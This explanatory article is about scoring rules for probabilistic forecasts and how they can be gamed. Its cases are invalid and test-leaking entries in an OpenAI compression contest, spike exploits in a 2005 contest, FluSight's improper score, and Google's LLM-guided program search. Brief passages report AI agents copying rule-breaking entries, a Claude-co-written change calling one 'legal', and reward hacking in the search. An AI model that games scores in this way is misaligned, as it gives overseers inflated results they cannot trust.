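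leon2k2k2k, in *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, explains why this fails, crediting the argument to another participant. Suppose two tokens of two bytes each start with "a" and have a probability of 25% each, while the single-byte token "b" has 50%. The square root of 25% is 50%, so the two tokens together give the byte "a" 100%. With 50% for "b", the total is 150%. The correct probability of "a" is simply 50%, the sum for all the tokens that start with it.

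Without PPM-D, the error is harmless and easy to miss, because the probabilities assigned to each token's bytes multiply back to the token's original probability. The error becomes harmful once a second forecast can improve some bytes and not others.

For example, in one passage the network's loss on the token " today", which starts with a space, was 8.85 nats. The equal split assigned 1.48 nats to each of its six bytes. But the network had given the space a probability of over 99%, so almost all of the loss came from the letters that followed. PPM-D also gave the space a probability close to 1, so the mixture appeared to reduce the loss by 1.42 nats on a byte that the network had already predicted. Mixing appeared to lower the loss on the whole token to 4.86 nats. With correct byte probabilities, mixing raised it slightly, to 9.02 nats.

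The same reversal occurred in the overall score:

| Forecast | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.083 |
| Network and PPM-D, equal split | 1.032 |
| Network and PPM-D, correct byte probabilities | 1.121 |

The invalid calculation turned a loss of 0.038 into an apparent gain of 0.051. One of the entries with this fault was leon2k2k2k's own.

### Learning from text before scoring it

Other rejected entries had used the validation text too early. aamodbhatt's *Record* (2026) built a cache from the text on a first pass, then used the filled cache to score some of the early parts again. It scored 0.118, compared with about 1.16 for the network alone. An organiser closed the entry because the second pass scored tokens that the program had trained on in the first. Three training runs agreed to within 0.0001, so the result would have passed a significance test.

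The program in minh-stakc's *Record* (2026) trained on each document several times and counted only the scores from the last round. It scored 0.8173, and the organiser ruled the method "equivalent to training on test".

anthonymaio, in *Return to the Competition*, describes a smaller-scale version. The main network stayed fixed, but the program adjusted a few extra parameters to each group of 96 tokens before scoring those same tokens. More rounds of adjustment kept improving the score, from 0.946 with 16 rounds to 0.663 with 64, at which point the program was fitting 1,536 parameters to 96 tokens. Other participants had found a direct test for this fault: changing one of the tokens to be predicted altered the forecasts at other positions, including earlier ones that should not have depended on it.

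anthonymaio then wrote a version that adjusted the parameters using only earlier text. By that account, the gain shrank from 0.366 to 0.017. The scores given are 1.1775 with the adjustment and 1.1602 without it, however, which would make it a slight loss. Either way, nearly all of the original gain had come from the text being scored.

### Why learning from scored text is allowed

OpenAI let programs learn during the evaluation. According to *Update README.md*, a program could train on validation tokens "you've already evaluated your model on", because OpenAI had already graded them. The three coin tosses show why the order of grading and training matters. The table compares a forecast that never learns, one that learns from each toss after predicting it, and one that sees all three tosses before predicting them.

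| Forecast | Three heads, or three tails | Each of the other six sequences | Total for all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Learns after each toss | 0.250 | 0.083 | 1 |
| Fits the frequency of heads to all three tosses | 1 | 0.148 | 2.89 |

The second forecast starts at 50% for heads, and raises this to 67% after one head and 75% after two. Three heads therefore get ½ × ⅔ × ¾, or a quarter. This forecast gives repetitive sequences more probability than the fair coin does and the others less, and the total is still one. The third forecast gives some sequences more probability than the fair coin does and none less, so its total exceeds one.

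Learning too early is thus another normalisation failure, though it is hard to see. The third forecast's probabilities for heads and tails add up to one at each toss, but its probabilities for whole sequences don't, as in the coin-toss programs whose parameters depended on the outcome. Checking the probabilities at each token would therefore not be enough. The script also has to withhold the text until the program has made its forecast.

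The rules allowed programs to learn from text they had already scored, and this contributed to the final records. The best programs scored a piece of a document, then adjusted a small add-on to the network before scoring the next piece. They discarded the add-on at the end of each document. At certain points they also updated the main network using all the documents scored so far.

The resulting score is valid, but it measures the network together with its learning procedure. It also depends on the correct text arriving soon after each forecast, as it does on a phone keyboard when the user types the next word. If someone deploys the network without the learning procedure, its forecasts will usually be worse than the score suggests.

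### How invalid ideas spread

OpenAI observed that when an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. Agents that judged such an entry by its score had no reason to doubt it. For example, two weeks after the organiser closed minh-stakc's entry, another participant submitted a code change, co-written by Claude, that listed the entry among the best "legal" ones and described its own method as following the same pattern. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, too many for people to read, so it built a program based on its coding agent Codex to flag suspicious ones for human review.

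Copying also spread an honest mistake. On the last day, several entries had claimed scores as low as 1.043, when the best valid score was 1.0576. leon2k2k2k traces the improvement to a data preparation script that participants had been sharing for weeks. The validation set consisted of documents 0 to 49,999, but by default the script started the training data at document 10,000, so the models had trained on 80% of the validation documents. Most of the participants didn't know. The participant who submitted the 1.043 entry had found and corrected the error eight days earlier, then accidentally reintroduced it.

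This leak improved the score by only about 0.015, probably because such small models can't memorise much of the text they process in ten minutes. People examined the code at once when a submission claimed 0.1, but 1.043 looked like another of the contest's many small improvements.

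## The 2005 predictive uncertainty contest: unlimited reward for narrow spikes

Some rejected Parameter Golf entries scored well because their probabilities added up to more than one. A normalised forecast can also earn an unlimited log score if exact values recur in the data. Entrants in an earlier contest exploited this.

The PASCAL network, a European research group, held the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge in late 2004 and discussed the results at a workshop in April 2005. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006) explains that the aim was to see how well learning algorithms could produce probability forecasts instead of single best guesses. Twenty groups competed on two classification tasks and three regression tasks, where the quantity to predict is a number. The organisers scored the regression tasks by squared error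 and the NLPD. *Exploring Prediction Uncertainty in Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2016) credits them with proposing the NLPD as a test measure, though the log score is much older.

Kohonen and Suomela (2005), in *Lessons Learned in the Challenge*, report coming first, second and last on the three regression tasks. They won on the Outaouais data set, which had 37 input variables and 29,000 training points. They noticed that 23 of the inputs divided the data into about 3,500 small groups, each of which looked like a series of measurements over time. Almost every group contained both training and test points. They forecast each test point by taking the value of its nearest neighbour in the group and adding the spread of differences seen between training points about that far apart in time. Their squared error was worse than some competitors' (0.056 against 0.038), but their NLPD was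 the best, at −0.88 against −0.65 for the runner-up.

Here the NLPD worked as intended, rewarding a better description of the uncertainty. But the method relied on how the organisers had divided the data, and it would have had no neighbour to start from in a completely new series. Kohonen and Suomela themselves ask, "Did we model the phenomenon or abuse the data set?"

### Peaks on the integers

They came second on Gaze, where the targets were whole numbers between 122 and 1,000. They began by forecasting a normal distribution and approximated its curve with a few flat blocks. Then they replaced the tallest block with narrow peaks, one on each integer. Each peak was 2 × 10⁻¹³ wide and had a density of 1.5 × 10¹⁰.

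Each peak contains a probability of 0.003, which is its width times its density. Spread evenly over one unit, the same probability would have a density of 0.003, and the loss would be 5.8 nats. In a peak, the loss is −23.4 nats. Using peaks therefore lowers the loss by 29.2 nats whenever the target falls on one, although the forecast gives that integer no more probability than the even spread would.

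If one test target in a hundred fell on a peak, the average would improve by 0.29, more than the winning margin of 0.23 on Outaouais. The peaks were about as narrow as double-precision arithmetic allows for numbers of this size. Even these peaks earned only second place, so the winner may well have exploited the integers too.

In the third task, Stereopsis, the targets clustered tightly around ten values. Narrow forecasts also improved scores there, but the gain was limited because the values within each cluster still varied slightly.

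### Why the NLPD has no minimum

As a simpler example, suppose that 95% of outcomes come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 5% are exactly 0, perhaps because an instrument records 0 when the signal is weak. A forecast that uses only the normal distribution has a density of 0.4 at 0. Moving 10% of its probability into a spike at 0 that is one millionth wide raises the density there to about 100,000.

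For the 5% of outcomes that are exactly 0, the loss falls from 0.92 to −11.51, which lowers the average by 0.05 × 12.43, or 0.62. For the rest, the density falls by a tenth, which raises the average by 0.95 × 0.105, or 0.10. The NLPD therefore falls by 0.52, and narrower spikes lower it further:

| Width of spike | Density in spike | Change in NLPD |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 100 | −0.18 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100,000 | −0.52 |
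| 10⁻¹² | 10¹¹ | −1.21 |

The forecast is still normalised, with 90% of the probability in the normal curve and 10% in the spike. Putting the right amount of probability in the spike even improves the NLPD, since 5% scores better than 10% at any of these widths. The problem is the width, because each tenfold narrowing of the spike lowers the average NLPD by another 0.115, without limit.

The proof that the NLPD is strictly proper assumes that the outcomes come from a density. A distribution with a repeated exact value has no density, because it places positive probability on a single point. A forecast density can only approximate that point with a spike, and a narrower spike always approximates it better, so no forecast minimizes the NLPD.

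Rounding turns every recorded value into such a point, and many data sets also have a few especially common values. *C2FAR* (2023), a paper on time-series forecasting, gives dollar amounts with two decimal places as an example. It advises against training very flexible density models directly on the log score of such data, because training may use their flexibility to make spikes.

An automated search could produce the same narrow spikes by accident. If an agent adds a mixture component and lets the fitting procedure choose its width, the component can shrink onto a repeated value. The score would also improve on a final test set, because the same value recurs there.

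### Scoring intervals

One remedy is to score the probability of an interval. If an instrument rounds to the nearest multiple of w, a recorded value y means that the quantity was somewhere between y − w/2 and y + w/2. With F as the forecast's cumulative distribution (the probability of an outcome at or below a given value), the loss is

−log( F(y + w/2) − F(y − w/2) )

This loss can't be negative, because no probability exceeds one. On Gaze, w is 1, so each of Kohonen and Suomela's peaks would get a loss of 5.8 nats, the same as if its probability were spread evenly over the unit. For a smooth forecast, the interval's probability is roughly the forecast's density times w, so the change adds about −log w to each smooth model's loss and barely affects the differences between them.

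The script has to calculate two cumulative probabilities for each point instead of one density, which can be slow for complicated models. Someone must also know the measurement precision and set w before the search starts. The intervals must cover every possible outcome, so the lowest and highest should be open-ended.

Scoring forecasts by wide intervals discards the detail within each interval. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) divides the whole range of outcomes into ten intervals to compare models that forecast densities with models that forecast classes. Suppose the range is 1,000 units, each interval is 100 wide, and the outcomes are normal around the middle of one interval with a standard deviation of 5. A forecast with the right mean but a standard deviation of 20 has an expected NLPD 0.92 worse than the true forecast's. Its interval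 score is only 0.01 worse, because both forecasts put nearly all their probability in the same interval.

*C2FAR* builds the intervals into the model, which forecasts a coarse interval and then finer ones within it. The model can still learn that prices often end in the same digits, but its spikes can't be narrower than the finest interval.

### The continuous ranked probability score

Kohonen and Suomela recommended a different remedy for future contests: the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, either instead of the NLPD or alongside it. It compares the forecast's cumulative distribution with that of a perfect forecast, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

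CRPS(F, y) = ∫ ( F(u) − 1[u ≥ y] )² du

Here 1[u ≥ y] is 1 if u is at least y and 0 otherwise. The same score has a second form that is easier to interpret:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, so probability close to the outcome earns credit even if it misses. On its own, this term would favour putting all the probability on one central value. The second term corrects for that by subtracting half the average distance between two draws.

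*Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) lists practical advantages of the CRPS: it works for discrete, continuous and mixed forecasts, has the same units as the outcome, and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. Kohonen and Suomela note that it can also score a forecast made up of simulated draws, for which the NLPD would be meaningless. The weighted interval score used in epidemic forecasting is closely related to the CRPS.

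In the example with 5% exact zeros, a very narrow spike containing the correct 5% of the probability lowers the expected CRPS from 0.5477 to 0.5471. Narrowing the spike further has almost no effect. A spike containing 10% scores the same as no spike, because both are five percentage points from the truth. The CRPS removes the reward for narrowness, but it also barely rewards finding a real feature of the data. A search with a few hundred held-out points could not reliably detect a gain of 0.0006.

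The CRPS and NLPD also treat overconfidence differently. The table adds the CRPS to the earlier comparison of three normal forecasts, where the truth has a standard deviation of 1:

| Standard deviation of forecast | Expected NLPD | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (overconfident) | 2.23 | 0.610 |
| 1 (true) | 1.42 | 0.564 |
| 2 (underconfident) | 1.74 | 0.656 |

The overconfident forecast scores worst under the NLPD, and the underconfident one scores worst under the CRPS. A search that can't reach the true distribution may therefore end with narrower forecasts under the CRPS than under the NLPD. Because the CRPS has the same units as the outcome, cases with large values can dominate its average, for example when one model forecasts sales for both a corner shop and a supermarket.

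### One miss in 500

Kohonen and Suomela came last because of the opposite problem. Their forecast gave almost no probability to an outcome that occurred. The Stereopsis task was to use an object's positions in two camera images to estimate how far away it was. The organisers' data came from a light on a robot arm, which had moved through ten separate planes of depth. Kohonen and Suomela guessed much of this from the data. They assigned each test point to one of ten clusters and made a narrow normal forecast within that cluster, with no allowance for choosing the wrong one. They forecast 499 of the 500 test points well, but put the other in the wrong cluster, which was enough to give them a huge NLPD.

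Murray and Snelson (2006), in *A Pragmatic Bayesian Approach to Predictive Uncertainty*, found the same ten clusters but gave each some probability in every forecast. Their NLPD was considerably better than any other entrant's, but their squared error was the worst in the contest. Squared error is calculated from the forecast's mean, and a small probability on a distant cluster can pull the mean away from the most likely cluster. For example, putting 1% on a cluster 100 units away moves the mean by one unit.

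Some invented numbers show how the two scores treat such a mistake. Suppose that the clusters are 14 units apart, the values within each have a standard deviation of 0.1, and one of 500 test points turns out to be in the cluster next to the predicted one. Three possible sets of forecasts would score as follows:

| Forecast | NLPD | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| All in one cluster, standard deviation 0.1 | 18.7 | 0.084 |
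| All in one cluster, standard deviation 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.181 |
| 99% in one cluster, 1% shared among the other nine | −0.86 | 0.087 |

With the narrow forecasts, the missed point is 140 standard deviations away, and its loss of 9,799 nats adds nearly 20 to the average over all 500 points. A standard deviation of 0.63 gives the best NLPD possible for a single normal curve of constant width, but it is six times too wide for the other 499 points. Giving 1% of the probability to the other clusters works much better, because it adds only 0.01 nats to the loss on each well-predicted point and cuts the loss on the missed one to about 6.

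The CRPS is slightly better for the forecasts that ruled out what happened. Because the CRPS is strictly proper, forecasts with exactly the right probability on the neighbouring cluster would have a better expected score than either set, but only 0.00006 better than forecasts that gave the cluster no probability.

### The argument over severity

In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten criticised the log score as too sensitive to small differences between very small probabilities. He also objected that one outcome with a forecast probability of zero outweighs any number of good forecasts. He thought a score should treat two rival forecasts symmetrically, so that the expected penalty for using the wrong one is the same whichever is right.

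The Brier score meets this condition and the log score does not. For example, suppose two forecasts give the same event probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million. If the first is right, the expected log penalty for using the second is 0.0059 nats. If the second is right, the expected log penalty for using the first is 0.0010 nats. The expected Brier penalty is about one millionth in both cases.

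The asymmetry has a good statistical justification. The event is a thousand times as probable under the first forecast as under the second, so if it happens, it is strong evidence for the first. The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of this ratio for all the outcomes together, and a milder score discards some of that evidence. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test on the same data is better at telling two fully specified hypotheses apart, for a given rate of false alarms, than one based on this ratio.

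Selten's objection is more persuasive when the score is meant to measure usefulness. A depth gauge that is right 499 times out of 500 may be very useful, even if its stated error ranges are indefensible. *Evaluation of Predictive Uncertainty*, part of the documentation for the software package Lightning UQ Box, repeats the related criticism that the log score can overemphasise tail probabilities, which it attributes to the contest's organisers. But the log score's severity is mostly helpful for a search meant to produce honest probabilities. In the invented example, the NLPD strongly rewards the simple repair, while the CRPS barely rewards it.

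But the severity helps only if a rare failure appears in the held-out data. With a true failure rate of one in 500, a held-out set of 200 points has a 67% chance of containing no failures. In that case, forecasts that rule out failures would score about 0.01 better than those that allow for them, and the loop would keep the wrong model. Kohonen and Suomela had checked their method on separate validation data, where it classified every point correctly by a wide margin. Murray and Snelson could allow for a failure without needing to see one, because they averaged over many plausible settings of their classifier, whose differing predictions put some probability on the other clusters.

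## Epidemic forecasting: an improper log score and a search on interval scores

The organisers of the US flu forecasting contests also softened the log score by counting near misses as correct. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run these contests, called FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. Every week, research teams forecast the share of outpatient visits due to flu-like symptoms in each of the next four weeks, as well as when the season would begin, when it would peak and how high the peak would be. For each question, they divided their probability among bins one week wide for dates and a tenth of a percentage point wide for shares of visits.

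The CDC introduced a log score in 2014–15 and modified it before the following season, according to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* defines the modified score as the logarithm of the total probability in the correct bin and the bins on either side. Later contests still counted one neighbouring bin on each side for dates, but five for shares of visits. Higher scores were better, and the maximum was 0.

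### Why counting neighbours rewards false certainty

Suppose there are three bins with true probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and one neighbour on each side counts as correct:

| Outcome | True probability | Score of the honest forecast | Score with everything on the middle bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bin | 25% | log 0.75 = −0.29 | 0 |
| Middle bin | 50% | log 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Upper bin | 25% | log 0.75 = −0.29 | 0 |
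| Average | | −0.14 | 0 |

The forecast that puts all its probability on one outcome gets a perfect score every time, although it is wrong half the time. A false forecast therefore has a better expected score than the true one, which makes the score improper.

Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, works out the incentive in general. Let d be the number of neighbours that count on each side. To "blur" a forecast, replace the probability of each bin with the average over that bin and its 2d neighbours. Then

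FluSight score of the forecast = log score of the blurred forecast + log(2d + 1)

Because the ordinary log score is proper, a team gets the best expected score when its blurred forecast matches its beliefs, which requires submitting a forecast sharper than those beliefs. The best submission can even give zero probability to the outcome the team thinks is most likely. In one of Bracher's examples, a forecaster believes the peak has a 60% chance of falling in week 2 and divides the rest among weeks 3 to 6. The best submission puts 91% on week 3, 9% on week 5 and nothing on week 2, which raises the expected score from −0.42 to −0.26.

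Bracher then sharpened the real forecasts of a successful team from Los Alamos National Laboratory for the 2016–17 season. The sharpening used only the forecasts themselves, with no knowledge of the outcomes, and it improved the average score on all seven questions:

| Question | Original forecasts | Sharpened forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, 1 week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Visits, 2 weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
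| Visits, 3 weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| Visits, 4 weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Start of the season | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Week of the peak | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Height of the peak | −0.62 | −0.59 |

The sharpened one-week-ahead forecasts were rows of spikes with gaps between them, which would be of little use to a health department.

Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose, but warned that it could happen by accident. Teams often tune their models by cross-validation on the contest's score, which favours forecasts that are too sharp. An automated search on that score would also favour such forecasts. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* describes a team that avoided most of this risk by using the ordinary log score, which counts only the correct bin, to choose the weights for combining its models.

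The rules also let a forecast's probabilities add up to slightly more than 1. *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (2017) reports that a submission got the minimum score of −10 if the sum was above 1.1. A team that scaled its probabilities up to just under that limit could have gained almost 0.095 per forecast, more than the sharpening gained on six of the seven questions.

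### The reply and the change of score

Nicholas Reich and colleagues, who included CDC staff and contestants, had already mentioned that the score was improper. Their published reply to Bracher discussed which scoring rules are useful in public health. The case for counting neighbours was that it measured "accuracy of practical significance" and that later corrections to the data hardly changed the score. An official planning for the winter may not care whether the share of visits is 3.1% or 3.3%. But the organisers could have collected honest forecasts under a proper score and reported the more intuitive measure beside it, as Bracher suggested.

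*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) applied several scores to 26 models from the 2016–17 contest, and every score ranked the same three models first. Two other models did fairly well when the score also counted probability on neighbouring values, but exceptionally badly under the ordinary log score. Their central forecasts were accurate, but their distributions were too narrow. The comparison used forecasts that teams had already submitted, so it can't show how the teams would have tuned their models under a different rule.

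FluSight switched to the ordinary log score in 2019–20, as *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* reports. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's criticism and the response to it. The new score was still improper, as Bracher and colleagues point out, because it had a floor of −10. A probability below about 0.005% scores −10 anyway, so a team loses nothing by cutting it to zero and moving it to other outcomes, though this distortion is far smaller than the old one.

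### The weighted interval score

FluSight moved to hospital admissions in 2021–22, and its organisers adopted the weighted interval score (WIS), which a similar COVID-19 project had already used. Bins suit a percentage that stays within a familiar range, but admissions can vary from a handful in one state to thousands in another. Teams therefore submit 23 quantiles of their forecast. A team's 90% quantile, for example, is the number it gives admissions a 90% chance of staying at or below.

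One of these quantiles is the median. The others form 11 pairs, each of which marks the ends of an interval. If an interval from l to u should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, then

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

where the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. Lower is better. Suppose that a team's 80% interval runs from 40 to 100 admissions, so α is 0.2. If there are 70 admissions, the score is the width, 60. If there are 110, the interval misses by 10, and the score is 60 + 10 × 10 = 160.

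Because of the multiplier 2/α, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the quantiles they actually believe. Raising the upper end by one admission adds 1 to the width and reduces the penalty by 10 if the outcome is above the original end. This improves the expected score only if the chance of such an outcome exceeds 10%, so the best upper end is the 90% quantile. By the same reasoning, the best lower end is the 10% quantile.

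For K intervals, a median m and an outcome y, the WIS is

WIS = [ ½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × interval scoreₖ ] / (K + ½)

With these weights and many evenly spaced intervals, it approximates the CRPS.

Bracher and colleagues state that the WIS is proper for any non-negative weights. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* calls it strictly proper, which is true in a limited sense. If every weight is positive and each true quantile is unique, then only the true quantiles minimise the expected WIS. But many distributions share the same 23 quantiles and so get the same score. The highest quantile is 99%, so a forecast could place the last 1% of its probability just above that point or at a million admissions without changing its WIS. The WIS therefore gives a search no reward for describing the most extreme outcomes correctly.

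Bracher and colleagues use two forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed to illustrate how the WIS differs from the log score. One has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If 190 patients need beds, the first forecast gets a slightly better log score (−9.37 against −9.69, with higher scores better) because its upper tail is heavier. The second gets a better WIS (88.9 against 105.3, with lower scores better), according to the figures in *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022). They argue that the second forecast would have led to better preparation, but accept that the log score may be more suitable where one badly misleading forecast would do great harm.

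As with the CRPS, the largest values dominate the average WIS, and here they come from large states and busy weeks. Bracher and colleagues think this is right, since an error of 200 deaths matters more than an error of two. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) considers taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring. A forecast of 10 admissions when there are 20 then gets a worse score than a forecast of 1,000 when there are 1,100. The score stays proper, because the logarithm of a quantile is the same quantile of the logarithms. But Bosse (2024) found that the transformation changed the ranking of forecasters.

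### Google's search for forecasting programs

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, used the WIS to guide a search for programs that forecast US hospital admissions for COVID-19. Their system at Google is called Empirical Research Assistance, or ERA. The journal Nature published the work in May 2026, as Dorfman and Brenner (2026) announced in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*. Each search worked as follows:

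1. ERA picks one of the programs written so far. It favours programs that rank highly, with a bonus for those it has seldom developed further.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads that program and its score and writes a new version.
3. ERA runs the new program and calculates its WIS on the validation weeks.
4. It adds the new program to the tree, whatever its score, and starts again.
5. After 2,000 programs, it returns the one with the best score.

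Unlike AutoStan, ERA can return to any earlier program when the current line of development stops improving, so it is less likely to get stuck. It also compares many more programs on the same data.

For the main experiment, Aygün and colleagues replayed the 2024–25 season. The programs forecast admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. For each stretch of the season, ERA ran a new search that used the preceding six weeks for validation and earlier data, back to August 2020, for training. The chosen program then forecast the next two weekly rounds. Over the season, these forecasts had an average WIS of 26, about 10% better than the 29 of the CDC's official ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many expert teams.

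In a separate experiment, ERA tried a range of forecasting strategies. It rebuilt eight contestants' models from short public descriptions, and six of the rebuilt models scored better than the originals. It also combined pairs of these models and tried ideas from two other Google research systems. Validation used the six weekly rounds from 22 February to 29 March 2025, and the test used the three from 5 to 19 April. Fourteen strategies beat the official ensemble in the test. Ten of them were combinations, many of which paired a more complex model with either a model of the usual seasonal pattern or a simple statistical model of recent trends.

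The fourteen successes are not independent of one another. ERA tested at least 37 strategies, many of which shared components, and the three rounds covered only six different weeks of admissions. If the ensemble did badly in those weeks, many related programs could beat it at once.

*Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026) reports a different problem, which arose in a program search on US flu data. An outer search chose each program's structure, and an inner search fitted its parameters. When the inner search stopped too early, the outer search overfitted to the resulting scores. An unfinished fit can make a good structure look bad, much as autoresearch's five-minute limit can favour models that merely learn quickly. The programs' log score also had a minimum variance, which prevents the narrow spikes that the 2005 contest rewarded.

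### Why past data can flatter a forecast

Random splits suit photographs but not time series, because they put data from after the held-out weeks into the training set. If week 10 is held out and weeks 9 and 11 are in the training data, a program can score well by interpolating. Suppose the logarithm of admissions changes each week by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.1. A forecast four weeks past the last available data then has an error with a standard deviation of at least 0.2, while averaging the weeks before and after the missing one gives an error of only 0.07. The program would look almost three times as accurate as any real four-week forecast could be. Kohonen and Suomela won the Outaouais task partly because its random split left neighbours of the held-out points in the training data.

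ERA's splits were chronological, which removes the worst of this problem. But forecasts reach several weeks ahead, so the periods can still overlap. A validation forecast from 29 March extends to the week ending 19 April, while the test began on 5 April. Unless the validation scores excluded such late outcomes, the programs were chosen partly on outcomes that nobody forecasting on 5 April could have known. Those outcomes came from three of the six test weeks, and half of the test forecasts were for those weeks. A strict replay would score each validation forecast only if its outcome had arrived before the first test forecast.

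Data revisions also introduce hindsight. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, so the first count for a week often differs from the final one. If the first report says 900 admissions and the final count is 1,000, a team forecasting at the time starts with an error of 100 that a program given the final count avoids. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge that they used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season, while the official ensemble used the figures available each week. Part of the difference between 26 and 29 may therefore come from better data. The search could also favor programs that rely too heavily on the latest count, which would make their forecasts worse in live use. Saving a dated copy of the data every week and giving each program only the copy that existed on the forecast date would remove this hindsight.

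Even with perfect records, the next wave may differ from the last. Suppose admissions have been falling by 10% a week and now stand at 1,000. One program assumes that the trend will continue and forecasts 729 admissions in three weeks, while another assumes no change and forecasts 1,000. If the decline continues, the trend program is exactly right and the other is wrong by 271. If the wave turns and admissions rise by 10% a week, they reach 1,331, so the trend program is wrong by 602 and the other by 331. A six-week validation period may contain no turning point, so a search could choose the trend program just before the wave turns.

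Scoring 52 states and territories gives less protection than scoring 52 independent places would, because their epidemics tend to rise and fall together. If the difference between two programs' scores in the same week has a correlation of 0.3 between any two places, all 52 provide about as much information as three independent ones. The paired standard error suggested for AutoStan, which assumes independent points, would then be about four times too small. A longer validation period would include more turning points, but also older data from variants and levels of immunity that no longer apply. ERA's repeated six-week searches adapt quickly but make noisier choices.

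### Forecasts submitted in advance

Forecasts submitted before the outcomes are known cannot benefit from later data revisions or leaked outcomes. *Four ways Google Research scientists have been using Empirical Research Assistance* (Google Research, 2026) reports that a Google team began sending weekly flu forecasts to the CDC's contest in November 2025 and later added COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). By April 2026, its forecasts were at or near the top of the public rankings for flu and COVID-19, which used the WIS on a logarithmic scale. RSV had no public ranking.

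*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the whole 2025–26 season. An ensemble of several of the machine-written models consistently matched or outperformed the CDC's ensembles for the three diseases. This is much stronger evidence than the replay of 2024–25, because both sides had to forecast without knowing what would happen. It also supports using the WIS to guide a search, at least when people then test the resulting models on new weeks.

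Reich runs the public rankings for flu and COVID-19, and he is a consultant on the Google project and a co-author of its results. But the CDC had the forecasts before the outcomes were known, which limits how much his dual role could matter.

In retrospective experiments on the search, Martinson and colleagues also found that optimising errors on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, in which a program improves its score without doing the job its designers wanted. One plausible reason is that a program scored on raw counts can forecast small states badly and still score well if it forecasts large ones accurately. They also used an automated judge to check that programs followed the scientific theory they were supposed to implement, because the forecast score alone doesn't measure that.

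A single season is still a small sample. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) found that 6 of 23 models beat a simple baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second, while the official ensemble fell from second place to fifth. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that the Influpaint model ranked 24th of 27 by WIS in 2023–24 and that its 90% intervals contained only 72% of the outcomes. The next season, after its developers had revised the method and the training data, it was among the best.

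## Regression models chosen by cross-validated log score

Flu forecasters get new outcomes every week, but many researchers have one small data set and don't expect to get another. Holding out part of it leaves less data for fitting the model and makes the score noisy. Cross-validation, which Dürr suggested for AutoStan, uses every observation for both fitting and scoring. Statisticians have long used it to choose between regression models, which predict an outcome from other variables, and have studied how much searching among models can inflate the score. They have also found cases in which the model with the best score does forecast best but misleads a researcher who wanted to know something else.

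### Leaving out one observation at a time

Leave-one-out cross-validation, or LOO, fits a model to all the observations except one and scores its forecast for the one left out. It does this for each observation in turn and adds up the results:

LOO score = Σ log p(yᵢ | all observations except yᵢ)

The formula has no minus sign, so higher LOO scores are better. Dividing the total by −n, where n is the number of observations, turns it into an NLPD.

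In AutoStan's large regression problem, LOO could have scored each model on all 700 points instead of 200, which would have nearly halved the standard error of a comparison. It would also have included the outliers missing from the test set. But some of AutoStan's fits took about 50 minutes, and at that speed 700 fits, one for each held-out point, would take about 24 days for every edit.

*Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* introduced PSIS-LOO, which needs only one fit because it reuses the parameter values that the sampler drew for the full data set. It imitates a fit without observation i by giving each draw θ the weight 1/p(yᵢ | θ), because draws that make yᵢ improbable would have been more common if yᵢ had been missing. For example, suppose four draws give an observation densities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The plain average is 0.325, which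 overstates how well the model predicts the observation, because the observation helped to determine the draws. The weights are 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 10, and the weighted average is 0.229.

In this example, one draw has 57% of the total weight. *BayesTime* (2020) explains why the imbalance can get much worse: the posterior for the full data is usually narrower than the one without the observation, so a few draws in its tails can get enormous weights. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) fits a Pareto distribution to the largest weights and replaces them with smoother values from that distribution. The fit also gives a number k for each observation, which shows how extreme the weights are. If k is above 0.7, the shortcut is unreliable for that observation, and the researcher should refit the model without it. In an example from *Cross-validation for hierarchical models*, the shortcut made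 one model's total score 2.6 too high and its standard error too small, and exact refits corrected both.

An automated search would tend to keep models with errors like this one, because such errors raise the score. The loop should therefore check k before accepting an edit.

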